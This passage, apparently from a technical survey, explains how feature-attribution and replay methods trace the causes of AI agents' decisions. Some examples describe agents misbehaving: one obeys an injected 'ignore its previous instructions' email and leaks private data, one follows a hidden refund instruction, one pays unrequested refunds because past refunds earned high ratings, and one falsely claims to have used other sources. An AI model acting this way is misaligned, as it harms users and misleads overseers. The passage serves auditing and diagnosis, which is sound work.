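Here *m* is the number of groups and *s* is the size of the group that contains feature *i*. The outer sum runs over every collection T of other groups, and Q contains the features in those groups. The inner sum runs over every set K of the other features in *i*'s group. The two weights are the usual Shapley weights, applied once between groups and once within the group.

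The Owen value also requires fewer subsets, because at most one group is ever partly present. An email of 20 sentences has 1,048,576 subsets of sentences. If the sentences form four paragraphs of five, the Owen value requires only 976 of them. Treating each paragraph as a single feature requires only 16, but gives no scores for individual sentences.

Naudot and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fraud detector. A location mismatch, a foreign internet address and the use of a VPN are all signs that someone is logging in from a suspicious place. Scoring them as a single feature measures their total contribution, while the Owen value also divides that total among them. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses the Owen value in this way for a model that forecasts electricity load. It scores past load as one group alongside the other inputs,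 then splits that score among the seven previous days.

The analyst still has to choose the groups. Grouping features by where the data is stored would put the courier's field with the loyalty record if both happen to be in the same file.

| Features and groups | Courier's field | Warehouse's field | Lateness in total | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness as one feature | – | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
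| Two fields, no groups | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Two fields grouped together | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Courier's field grouped with loyalty | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the last row, one field scores twice as high as the other, although the agent treats them identically. The Owen value guarantees equal scores for interchangeable features only if they belong to the same group. Naudot and colleagues also warn against comparing scores computed with different groups, because changing the groups changes the game. A shop that regrouped its features between two audits could easily mistake the result for a change in the agent.

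Software often splits facts in this way without the analyst noticing. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) studies an income model that converts 12 facts about a person into 106 columns of numbers. Scoring the columns would have given occupation alone 15 scores, so Patel scored the 12 facts instead. Another common solution is to add up the scores of a fact's columns, as *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) does for race. But this sum can differ from the score the fact would get as a single feature. For lateness, adding the two fields' scores gives 0.33, while treating the fields as one feature gives 0.40.

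### One description, many inputs

An abstract feature usually covers many raw inputs. "Late" includes a parcel that came a day late and one that came three weeks late, and the agent may treat them differently. As with different wordings of an email, the analyst has to choose which cases to use, and the probability *g* becomes an average over them:

g(z) = Σ q(x|z) · π(a|x)

Here *z* is the description, *x* is a raw input that fits it, and q(x|z), which the analyst chooses, is how often *x* represents *z*. The agent determines π.

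Suppose the refund agent grants a loyal customer's request with probability 0.3 if the parcel was on time, 0.45 if it was one day late, and 0.95 if it was at least a week late. If nine in ten late parcels are at least a week late and the rest are one day late, the average probability for late parcels is 0.9, as before. An analyst who uses this average would report that lateness adds 0.6. One who always represents "late" by a one-day delay would report 0.15, and one who always uses a delay of at least a week would report 0.65. All three would describe their result as the effect of lateness on a loyal customer's refund.

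Hwang and colleagues show that the same problem can affect a feature as simple as age. They explained an income prediction for one person, then sorted ages into 12 equal ranges, replaced each age with the median of its range, and explained the prediction again. The model had not changed, but age fell from the most important feature to the fifth most important. They point out that a lender worried about a discrimination claim could look for ranges that make age seem unimportant, and they designed an automatic search for such ranges.

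Patel worked out why the scores change. For Kernel SHAP, putting ages into ranges is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person of a different age, using reference cases whose ages have also changed. In one version with three ranges, everyone aged between 44 and 90 counts as 67, so the explanation for a 45-year-old is actually for a 67-year-old who is otherwise the same.

Patel also measured how much of the movement was noise from the explanation method. Keeping the model fixed, Patel explained predictions for 120 people using six ways of dividing ages. Kernel SHAP's score for age moved by more than its run-to-run variation in all six. LIME's score did so in only two, partly because LIME varied more between runs. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, while 45% to 94% had a large change in the Kernel SHAP score for age without a change in predicted class.

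In Patel's study, however, the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. This makes the drop from first to fifth look unusual, although the two studies used different data and models. A dishonest lender could still mislead an applicant, because the lender needs only one division of ages that produces the desired ranking for that applicant. An analyst can also use ranges by accident, since LIME's standard software divides every continuous feature into quartiles by default.

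It is therefore reasonable for an analyst to replace the detail with a description only if they report how they turned the description into an input. For the refund agent, they would state which delays they used to represent "late" and how often they used each one. With a few more queries, they can also check whether the probability varies among those delays, which shows whether "late" is a useful feature.

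### From pixels to concepts

The gap between raw inputs and descriptions is widest when people interpret saliency maps. A map scores pixels, but viewers usually describe it in terms of objects and aims, such as an agent watching the ball or aiming for a gap. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reports the main test of whether such descriptions are justified.

They first surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents. These 11 papers made 46 separate claims. All 46 treated bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One of the 46, by Greydanus and colleagues, was that their Pong agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an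 agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of intervention, according to what changes:

| Intervention | Pixels | State of the game | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

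Saliency methods mostly distort the agent's input. Blurring the ball in Pong, for example, changes the picture but not the ball's position in the game. Testing a claim about a concept instead calls for changing the game while leaving the concept intact. If an agent responds to the concept of a gap in a wall, it should respond to a gap on the left as well as one on the right. Research on causation uses the term "fat-hand" for an intervention that also alters something the experimenter meant to leave alone.

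The researchers used Toybox, a rebuilt set of Atari games, because it let them set every object's position. They trained one kind of agent on two games and produced three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring and covering whole objects.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the wall and its tunnel sideways. The highlighting weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

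This is good evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels, but it doesn't show that the tunnel was irrelevant in its original place. The agent may have learned to use a tunnel only on the side where it usually dug one. The test also compared maps with each other. Measuring how often the agent hit the ball into the moved tunnel would have tested the claim about aiming more directly.

In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player, possibly because the agent used the score to decide where to go next. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, and made it count down from 3,000.

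All four changes affected the reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, but the highlighting of the score stayed close to the original pattern. For the maps made by covering objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

The maps correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, which a person might never have suspected without them. Changing the score disrupted the agent's play. But the maps looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly, so they couldn't show how it used the score.

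In Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to be highlighted more, as if the agent were watching for danger. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its highlighting in the maps made by covering objects. The relationship was weak and its direction varied from enemy to enemy, which was enough to cast doubt on the apparent pattern. When they then moved the highlighted enemies closer or farther away, the correlations were all close to zero, between −0.07 and 0.04.

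Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but cannot establish them. Their experiments cover one type of agent and two games, so they don't show how often explanations based on saliency maps are wrong. The survey is more worrying because it found that researchers hardly ever checked whether their explanations were correct.

Computational comparisons such as the one by Huber and colleagues check whether a map highlights the right pixels, but a map can pass and still mislead a viewer about which concepts the agent relies on. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) give an example from Pong in *HackAtari*. Maps of their agents highlight the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would expect from a competent player, but the agents mainly follow the opponent's paddle. In the standard game, the opponent moves up and down with the ball, so its position is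 a good guide to where the ball is.

The researchers showed this by changing the game's memory so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, on a scale from −21 to 21. Human players scored about the same in both versions (−13.7 and −12.2), and agents trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the change hadn't made the game much harder. The unfamiliar situation itself may also have lowered the agents' scores, but the researchers cite earlier work in which hiding the opponent had a similar effect.

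Using named features would not automatically have solved this problem. An analyst who listed only the ball and the agent's paddle would have missed the opponent. With all three on the list, the conditional rule would still tend to split the credit between the ball and the opponent's paddle, which move together in the normal game but not in the altered one.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended these tests to more than 200 variations of over 30 games. For 15 games, they also had about 130 people practise the original and then play a changed version, which was usually easier. People improved in 13 of the games. The pixel-based agent that coped best overall lost more than half its performance in 10 of them.

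They also tested agents that receive a list of objects and positions instead of pixels. Changing colours barely affected these agents, but most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops in performance. An agent can therefore rely on the wrong object even when its inputs are easy for an analyst to interpret. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, most researchers still interpret maps by eye, usually by inspecting a few moments from a single agent. That study supplements its own maps with experiments on behaviour.

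### Fitting two levels together

An analyst may want scores at two levels, such as sentences for an overview and words for detail. Scores computed separately for each level can conflict. For example, the highest-scoring word might belong to a sentence that scores close to zero. *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (Yoshikawa, Kimura and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids this by estimating both together.

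Their method, C2FA, extends LIME. It hides random sentences and records the model's output, then does the same with random words. It fits one linear surrogate to each set of results, with a score αⱼ for sentence *j* and a score βⱼd for word *d* in that sentence. The two surrogates must satisfy

αⱼ = Σ βⱼd for every sentence *j*

so each sentence's score equals the sum of its words' scores. Subject to that constraint, the method minimises

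L_H(α) + L_L(β) + λ_H Ω_H(α) + λ_L Ω_L(β)

As in LIME, each L term measures how badly a surrogate fits, and each Ω term is a penalty. Here the penalty is for large scores, and λ sets its strength. The constraint lets the two levels share information. If hiding a sentence has a large effect, the method treats that sentence as likely to contain important words, even before it has tried many combinations of words.

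Yoshikawa and colleagues tested C2FA on sets of three to five photographs, with a model that detected whether any photograph in a set showed a cat. The photographs were the high-level features, and small regions within them were the low-level ones. With 50 low-level queries, C2FA located the cat about as accurately as the next-best methods did with 150. C2FA also ranked the photographs best when given only five high-level queries, but with 20, most methods did equally well.

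This test scores an explanation against the cat's position, which is known independently but is a fact about the picture rather than the model. If the model recognised cats partly by the sofas they sit on, a correct explanation would highlight the sofa and score lower for it.

They also explained a language model's judgements of 1,000 Amazon reviews as positive or negative. C2FA was best at finding the words whose removal changed the judgement. Its results for sentences were less clear. With only five sentence-level queries, it needed at least 200 word-level queries to beat a method designed for high-level features.

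The constraint saves queries, but it can hide a real difference between the levels. In the example with two lateness fields, suppose the analyst fits a linear surrogate to every subset, with equal weights and a constant term. Loyalty scores 0.4 when lateness is a single feature and 0.5 when the two fields are separate. Because the fit uses every subset, this difference isn't sampling error. It arises because separate fields make lateness present in three-quarters of the subsets instead of half, and loyalty has more effect when lateness is present. A joint fit that counts every subset once would give loyalty a score of 0.47 at both levels.

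Yoshikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may get worse when the levels really disagree, for example because the model reacts differently to a missing sentence than to a few missing words. They recommend checking how well each surrogate fits. A simpler precaution is to fit the two levels separately as well, if enough queries are available, and look into any large difference.

### Letting people choose the groups

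Sentences are convenient units, but a relevant fact may take up half a sentence or be spread over several. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts with words, sentences or paragraphs and then lets the user make any stretch of text a separate group. The user also defines the decision, such as whether the answer contains "no".

CafGa treats each group as one feature and estimates its Shapley value with Kernel SHAP. For every combination of groups, it samples ten responses from the model and records the share that meet the user's definition. It then measures fidelity with a deletion test and an insertion test. Both tests measure progress by the share of words removed or added, rather than groups, so that large groups don't have an unfair advantage.

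In one example, GPT-4o mini must decide whether to recommend a restaurant. One sentence describes steak tartare, which is raw, as the restaurant's "signature and only dish", and another states that the customer doesn't want to eat raw meat. The model correctly advises against the restaurant. Sentence-level scores highlighted both sentences but could not show which parts of them mattered. After the user separated phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", those phrases received high scores, and the fidelity measure rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

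Boyle and colleagues then ran a small study in which ten people, six of them with experience of machine learning, used CafGa to explain a model's answers in five kinds of task. The experienced users rated it 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use and the others 3.0, though both groups found it helpful for understanding the model. Four other people, who all work with AI, compared the resulting explanations with those from two automatic methods: MExGen, which divides up the text, and PartitionSHAP, which builds a hierarchy of groups. Averaged over the tasks, they chose the explanation with human-made groups 64% of the time, MExGen's 28%, and PartitionSHAP's 8%.

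The advantage was largest for questions that require combining several facts, where the judges preferred the human groups 75% of the time. In a task about finding errors in prompts, human groups and PartitionSHAP each won half the comparisons. With only four judges, the figures for individual tasks are very rough.

The judges chose the explanation they found most helpful, which may not be the most accurate. The fidelity measure is a partial check on accuracy, but Boyle and colleagues concede that it is partly circular, since both the scores and the test come from deleting text. A user who keeps adjusting the groups until the measure looks good may also be fitting noise, because an estimate of a true probability of 0.9 from ten responses has a standard error of about 0.09.

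### People or software

Automatic grouping takes less work and is harder to steer towards a particular answer, but the result depends on how the software chooses the groups. The PartitionExplainer in the SHAP package uses the Owen value with a hierarchy of groups, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* notes that analysts also use the Owen value for strongly correlated features. *ShapBPT* (2026) builds its hierarchy from the image, so its regions follow the picture rather than a fixed grid. Neither correlation nor appearance depends on the agent's decisions, so the software may group features that the agent treats very differently.

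*Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function instead, grouping features whose effects on its output can't be separated. For the refund agent, this would put lateness and loyalty in one set with a value of 0.8 and leave tone by itself with 0. This describes the agent accurately and avoids dividing the extra 0.4 that appears only when both facts are present. But a customer who wants to know whether the delay helped would learn only that the delay and loyalty together did.

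MExGen saves queries by scoring large sections first and dividing only the one with the highest score. Boyle and colleagues point out that this can miss important details in the other sections. If a customer mentions the delay in two paragraphs and either mention is enough to produce the decision, both paragraphs may score below one about loyalty, and MExGen would never divide them.

People are better at choosing groups that mean something to the reader, which is probably why the judges preferred their groups, but they are worse at anticipating what an agent will use. Few people would have thought to give a separate attribution score to the opponent's paddle in Pong or the displayed score in Amidar. Someone auditing the refund agent might group an angry sentence with the complaint about the delay, because both belong to the same grievance, and the group's score would then not show whether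 the agent rewarded anger.

In an audit, it is safer for a person to choose the groups before seeing any scores, and for software to test whether the groups hide differing effects. The auditor can split each high-scoring group and look for parts with different effects, such as the angry sentence. Low-scoring groups need the same check, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out within a group. In the first example, the sentence "The parcel was not late" scored 0, even though deleting one word from it would have tripled the customer's chance of a refund.

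## Decisions that depend on earlier steps

An agent that works in several steps reads the customer's request and what it wrote, looked up and did earlier in the run. Some inputs to its last decision therefore result from its earlier decisions, and a feature can affect the last decision by changing what the agent finds out along the way.

Suppose the refund agent first decides whether to look up the delivery record, and treats the parcel as on time if it doesn't. It looks up the record for 90% of polite customers but 50% of furious ones, and tone has no other effect. A loyal customer with a late parcel gets a refund with probability 0.9 if the agent has the record and 0.3 if it doesn't. Over the whole run, such a customer's probability of a refund is 0.84 if polite (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 0.60 if furious.

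An auditor might take a finished run, change the tone of the email and query the agent again for the last decision only. Tone would appear to have no effect, because the agent's history still contains the delivery record from the original run. This test measures only the direct effect of tone on the last decision. Running the agent again from the start gives the total effect, a drop of 0.24. A fairness audit should measure the total effect, because that is what the customer experiences. A developer needs both figures to see that the fault lies in the lookup and not in the final decision.

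### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

The result of a run may depend on different features than the actions do. Beechey and colleagues separate three things that an analyst might want to explain. Behaviour is the probability of an action. An outcome is a consequence of acting, which they measure by the expected return, the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer.

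All three explanations use Shapley values, but they define the value of a coalition S of features differently. For behaviour, it is the action probability averaged over states that match the state under study on the features in S. For outcomes, it is the expected return if the agent sees only the features in S whenever it is in the state under study, and all features everywhere else. The return can change only because the agent acts differently in that state. For predictions, it is the estimated return averaged over the matching states, and the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

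Their self-driving car shows how far the three can diverge. Each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10. At the first junction, turning either way leads to a return of 8, so hiding the road sign changes the car's choice but not its return. At the second junction, a left turn reaches the destination for a return of 9, while a right turn takes the car off the map for a return of −1. A car that has to guess there can expect 4. Under the averaging rule, the arrow and the distance on the sign always share the credit equally, and each gets these scores:

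| Junction | Behaviour (the turn it takes) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The prediction scores are negative at the first junction because the sign identifies a state with a return of 8, below the average of 8.5. A reader who mistook these scores for an explanation of behaviour would think the sign had made the car less likely to turn right.

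The same mistake can happen with real software. Beechey and colleagues report that several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's estimate of its return. This explains only the agent's predictions. In noughts and crosses between two perfect players, every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square gets any credit. Yet in one position from the paper, the agent loses unless it blocks a line, and the outcome scores are highest for the two squares the opponent has already taken.

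Averaging behaviour scores doesn't work as a summary of a long run under this removal rule, because for any given action, each feature's scores average to exactly zero over the states the agent visits. The coalition value is already an average over matching states, so averaging it again over all states gives the agent's overall probability of the action, whichever features are in S. Adding a feature therefore makes no difference on average. An analyst could instead average the absolute values of the behaviour scores. Outcome scores don't have to average to zero.

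Outcome scores take more computation because the analyst has to let the agent play on after each change. Beechey and colleagues treat a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper, with about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact calculation. Even for this game, they estimated the returns from simulated play.

### Revealing a run one step at a time

A language-model agent's history is a text that grows with every step. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this history to trace an action to the steps behind it. In one example, a customer-service agent pays a refund when the customer has only asked where a late parcel is. Nothing fails and the customer may be pleased, so a search for errors would find nothing. The agent pays the refund because of a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

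The method divides the history into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one action. It then reveals them to the model in order and measures how the log-probability of the final action *a* changes:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the refund agent starts with a 0.1 probability of granting a refund. It reads that the customer is loyal, which raises the probability to 0.3, and then that the parcel was late, which raises it to 0.9. Each fact triples the probability, so each has a gain of log 3, or 1.10. On the probability scale, 0.4 of the increase appears only when both facts are present, but on a logarithmic scale the two facts don't interact. This result depends on which action the analyst explains. The probability of a refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.1, so the second fact's gain is much larger in magnitude than the first's.

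The gains add up to the whole change in log-probability, as Shapley values would. But a Shapley value averages over every possible order, while the gain uses only the actual order. If the agent reads a courier's record and then a warehouse record, and either is enough to establish the delay, the courier's record gets the entire gain and the warehouse record gets nothing. The gain is therefore a reasonable measure of when the refund became likely but a poor measure of which record the refund depended on, since the agent would have done the same without the courier's record.

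Cutting a run short also puts the model in an odd situation. The method measures how likely the final refund would be straight after the customer's greeting, when the agent would normally look something up. A thought such as "I should grant this refund" may then have a large gain simply because it comes just before the action, even if an earlier record made that thought inevitable.

#### Sentences within a step

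Once the gains have identified an important component, the method scores its sentences. Let H be the history up to and including that component. Each sentence *s* gets two scores:

Drop(s) = log p(a | H) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | H)

Drop measures whether the action needs the sentence, and is the same as leave-one-out. Hold measures whether the sentence is enough by itself. The final score is their sum, in which the terms for the full history cancel:

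Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | H without s)

Hold helps when a customer repeats a fact. Suppose an email mentions the delay five times and the probability of a refund is 0.9. Deleting either one mention or the greeting leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. If the model sees only one mention of the delay, the probability might be 0.3, compared with 0.1 if it sees only the greeting. The combined scores are then −1.10 for the mention and −2.20 for the greeting, which correctly ranks the mention higher.

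The drawback is that a model given only a single sentence has no instructions, tools or customer. Its probabilities may then have little to do with how the agent works, and a sentence that happens to share words with the action could score well. But because the history ends at the chosen component, the agent's later notes can't mask the effect of the original record, as they can with ContextCite.

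#### Eight runs

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs by Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message, in which the user had ignored the assistant's advice, bought an expensive laptop and used it to earn $800. In another, an agent leaked private data after reading an email, and the highest-scoring sentence was the one that told it to ignore its previous instructions. In a third, the agent failed to find a report, claimed to have used other sources and wrote a training manual anyway. The method traced this to the user's request, which had described the report's findings in detail.

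These explanations are plausible, but the numerical comparison also measured plausibility. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only those all five marked. They then checked how often each scoring method ranked one of these sentences highly.

| Scoring method | Marked sentence ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
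|---|---|---|---|
| Drop plus Hold | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 81% | 94% | 100% |
| ContextCite | 81% | 94% | 94% |

The fourth method used gradients and ran out of memory on long cases. In the cases it completed, a marked sentence was always among its top three, but these results don't belong in the same ranking as the other methods' because they exclude the cases where it failed. The memory failures matter more than its accuracy here, because long histories are where an analyst needs help.

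Drop plus Hold beats leave-one-out by one run in eight, which is too little to show that it is better. The test also covers only sentences inside components that the step-by-step gains had already selected, so it doesn't show whether the gains select the right components. And it measures agreement with people, who might all overlook something like a product's position on a page.

For most businesses, the bigger obstacle is access to log-probabilities, which many hosted models don't provide. The method needs the log-probability of a text the analyst supplies, following a history the analyst has edited. If the action is a whole paragraph, the analyst can't estimate its probability by counting repeated runs, because the agent may never write it the same way twice. The shop would have to estimate the probability of a simpler event instead, such as granting the refund. Qian and colleagues suggest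 replacing the log-probability with another measure, such as similarity of meaning, but leave this for future work.

### Several decisions in one action

An action such as "refund order 48213" combines the decision to give a refund with the choice of which order to refund. The step that first reveals the order number will have a large gain even if it did not affect the decision to give a refund, because no model could have predicted the number before that step.

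*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the auditor's question part of the input. In its example, an agent cancels a flight reservation. The choice to cancel traces back to the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. The paper's benchmark has 1,396 such questions, each with an annotated source step.

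They also don't need log-probabilities from the agent's own model. Instead, a small model with public weights reads the recorded run, and the method computes gradients through that model. To focus on the auditor's question, the method contrasts the recorded action with an alternative that leaves out the part in question, such as proceeding without a particular reservation number. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas leave-one-out took about 41 forward passes per question.

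The researchers compared the methods on 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, using three small models. With two of them, the gradient method ranked the right source first 57% and 54% of the time, while neither leave-one-out nor ContextCite exceeded 38%. With the third, leave-one-out was ahead by 45% to 38%. PrefixDelta, apparently a version of the step-by-step gain, did worst with all three. With one model, it ranked the right source first only 0.1% of the time but in the top three 42% of the time, which suggests that some uninformative step nearly always ranked first. This is a reason for caution about using such gains with very small models, but it is weaker evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model scoring its own actions.

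A system that combined the three small models and used a language model when they disagreed found the source for 64.5% of questions. The best large commercial model found it for 60.4% by reading the run.

Neither figure measures what caused GPT-4.1 to act. This system never queries the agent, so it would give the same answer for two agents that produced identical logs for different reasons. Liu and colleagues accept this and define their task as tracing the visible basis of an action. An auditor can use the system to find where a reservation number came from, but would have to run the agent to test whether tone influenced a refund.

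### Resampling a step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent. In the paper's main example, a message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issues the refund only carries out the decision made in the step before, even though it looks like the step at fault.

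To find the step that mattered, the method does the following for each step in turn:

1. Restore what the agent saw just before the step, with all its earlier actions unchanged.
2. Let the agent choose again.
3. Let it continue to the end, and record whether the result is bad.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the share of bad results with what happened in the original run.

Suppose the agent follows the hidden instruction 30% of the time. Resampling the decision to refund then lowers the rate of bad results from 100% to 30%, an effect of 0.7. Resampling the payment has no effect, because the agent has already decided to refund. But resampling the order lookup also has an effect of 0.7, even though the lookup is harmless, because the agent then makes the refund decision again.

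The size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah instead picks the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero, which here is the decision to refund. After that, letting the agent choose again no longer rescues the run. For a run of ten steps with 50 reruns per step, this takes 2,750 new decisions.

Resampling relies on the agent choosing differently by chance, which limits what it can find. If the agent fell for the hidden instruction every time, every rerun would end badly and resampling would show no effect for any step, even though the instruction was the cause. Baig and colleagues found in their hotel experiment that many current models repeat the same choice almost every time. For such an agent, the analyst has to change something instead of just rerunning the agent. Shah's software can also replace a tool's result, edit the history, force a particular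 action or switch to another model. Replacing the customer's message with one that lacks the hidden instruction would reveal the instruction's effect immediately.

The step the method selects can also depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of correcting itself just before it pays. With 20 reruns, that chance is too small to distinguish from zero, so the method selects the earlier decision. With 200 reruns, it is detectable, and the method selects the payment step, although the agent is the same. Reporting the effect of every step, as Shah's software does, lets a reader see this dependence.

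*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a chosen alternative, reruns the steps after it and looks for small changes that turn failure into success. This works even if the agent always repeats its mistake. But the repaired step isn't necessarily the cause, since forcing a refusal at the last moment would prevent any wrongful refund, whatever had led to it. *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly judges a diagnosis by whether a replacement action changes the result when the run is replayed. It also tests a live supervisor able to step in only just before an irreversible action.

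#### Failures with two causes

Blaming a single step fails when two mistakes are jointly responsible. For example, an agent might issue a wrongful refund only if it both misreads the delivery record and overlooks the returns policy. Each mistake then appears fully responsible, as it would with leave-one-out.

Shah uses Shapley values for such cases, treating steps, rather than features, as the players. A step counts as present if the agent must repeat its original action there, and as absent if it may choose again. The value of a coalition is the probability of a bad result.

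In a synthetic test, Shah built a three-step model in which the result is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The exact total to explain is 0.91, which implies that each of these steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The probability of a bad result is therefore 0.09 with neither step held fixed, 0.3 with one, and 1 with both. Holding a step raises the probability by 0.21 if the other step is not held and by 0.7 if it is, so each step should get the average, 0.455. The software's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the irrelevant one, and they summed to 0.909.

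The single-step method does badly on the same model. If the two steps come one after the other, resampling the first also resamples the second. This has an effect of 0.91, while resampling only the second has an effect of 0.7, for a total of 1.61. The rule of taking the latest step would select only the second, although both are equally responsible.

The sum isn't exactly 0.91 because Shah doesn't store and reuse coalition values, as Naudot and colleagues recommend. Shah's reason is that reusing them would hide random variation and make the confidence intervals too narrow. A developer deciding which step to fix probably needs accurate intervals more than an exact sum.

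In another synthetic test, the method found the single decisive step, which was in the middle. These tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, a check that most attribution methods for agents haven't passed. But the tests don't show that the method finds the right step in a real agent's run, where nobody knows the answer. Shah also notes that the demonstrations used mock tools without real side effects, and that using a language model to judge the results adds noise.

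### Restoring the moment before a decision

Every rerun depends on the analyst being able to return the agent to the same point in its run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated environment whose tools failed at random. They saved the state at 24 moments from different runs, restored each several times and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model added variation.

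The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copy didn't include the position in the random number sequence, so different tools failed after the restart. Saving that position removed every difference.

An analyst who compared restored copies only with each other, or who looked only at final results, would have missed the fault. It changed no final result in this test, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp say its effect on agents run by language models is unknown. They found several earlier methods that rerun agents, including Shah's, but none that reported how well the restored state matched the original. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model, but the analyst can still check whether unedited reruns lead to the same mix of results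 as the original agent.

Editing the history can also create contradictions, because earlier actions may have changed the world as well as the record. If the refund agent has already paid €40 and the analyst deletes the payment from its history, the history no longer matches the customer's account, and the agent's next action may be a response to that mismatch. To measure the full effect of the payment, the analyst has to go back to before it happened or change both the history and the account.

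Editing an agent's history while keeping the facts about the world fixed can isolate influences that a list of those facts would leave out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment from *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) that moved identical false statements between a model's earlier thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected a statement changed by 23 to 93 percentage points depending on its apparent source. An analyst of the refund agent might therefore list "the customer says the parcel was late" and "the agent noted that the parcel was late" as different features.

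### Attribution compared with reading the log

Many developers diagnose a failed run by reading its log, or having a language model read it, without rerunning anything. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that this is the better approach for agents, and that feature attribution cannot reliably locate failures in a run.

The evidence comes from an agent based on o4-mini, which attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 read each log without being told whether the agent had succeeded, and flagged six kinds of problem, such as using a tool incorrectly or losing track of the state of the task. The clearest difference was in losing track, which GPT-5 flagged in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 38% of runs with this flag and 74% of runs without it.

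For the comparison with attribution, the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six flags and computed SHAP scores for it. Failure to follow the user's intent had the highest average score, at 0.47, followed by losing track and incorrect tool use, both at 0.42. They conclude that the scores can summarise what tends to go with failure but can't diagnose a particular run.

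The conclusion is right about these scores, but they explain the logistic regression, not the agent. The regression's inputs are flags recording GPT-5's assessments of finished runs. Two runs with the same flags get the same scores, even if one went wrong at the second step and the other at the twentieth. No attribution method could recover the step from the flags, because they don't record it. The paper's other attribution experiment explained classifiers of job advertisements, so neither experiment varied an agent's inputs and observed its decisions. The finding therefore doesn't apply to leave-one-out, ContextCite or Shah's method, which all measure how the model responds to a change.

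The evidence for reading logs also has weaknesses. The flag percentages fit 31 successful runs and 19 failures, but the paper's count for the same 50 tasks is 28 and 22. With so few runs and six flags to compare, chance could explain part of the largest difference. GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), so a flag can mark a real mistake that didn't make the run fail. The researchers didn't compare the flags with known causes of failure, and they acknowledge that their conclusions are mainly correlational.

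Reading has often done poorly when researchers could check it against known answers. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% at naming the decisive step on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs. Newer models may well do better, as the 60.4% in the test by Liu and colleagues suggests, but that test involved finding the source of a reservation number, which is a different task from finding the cause of a failure.

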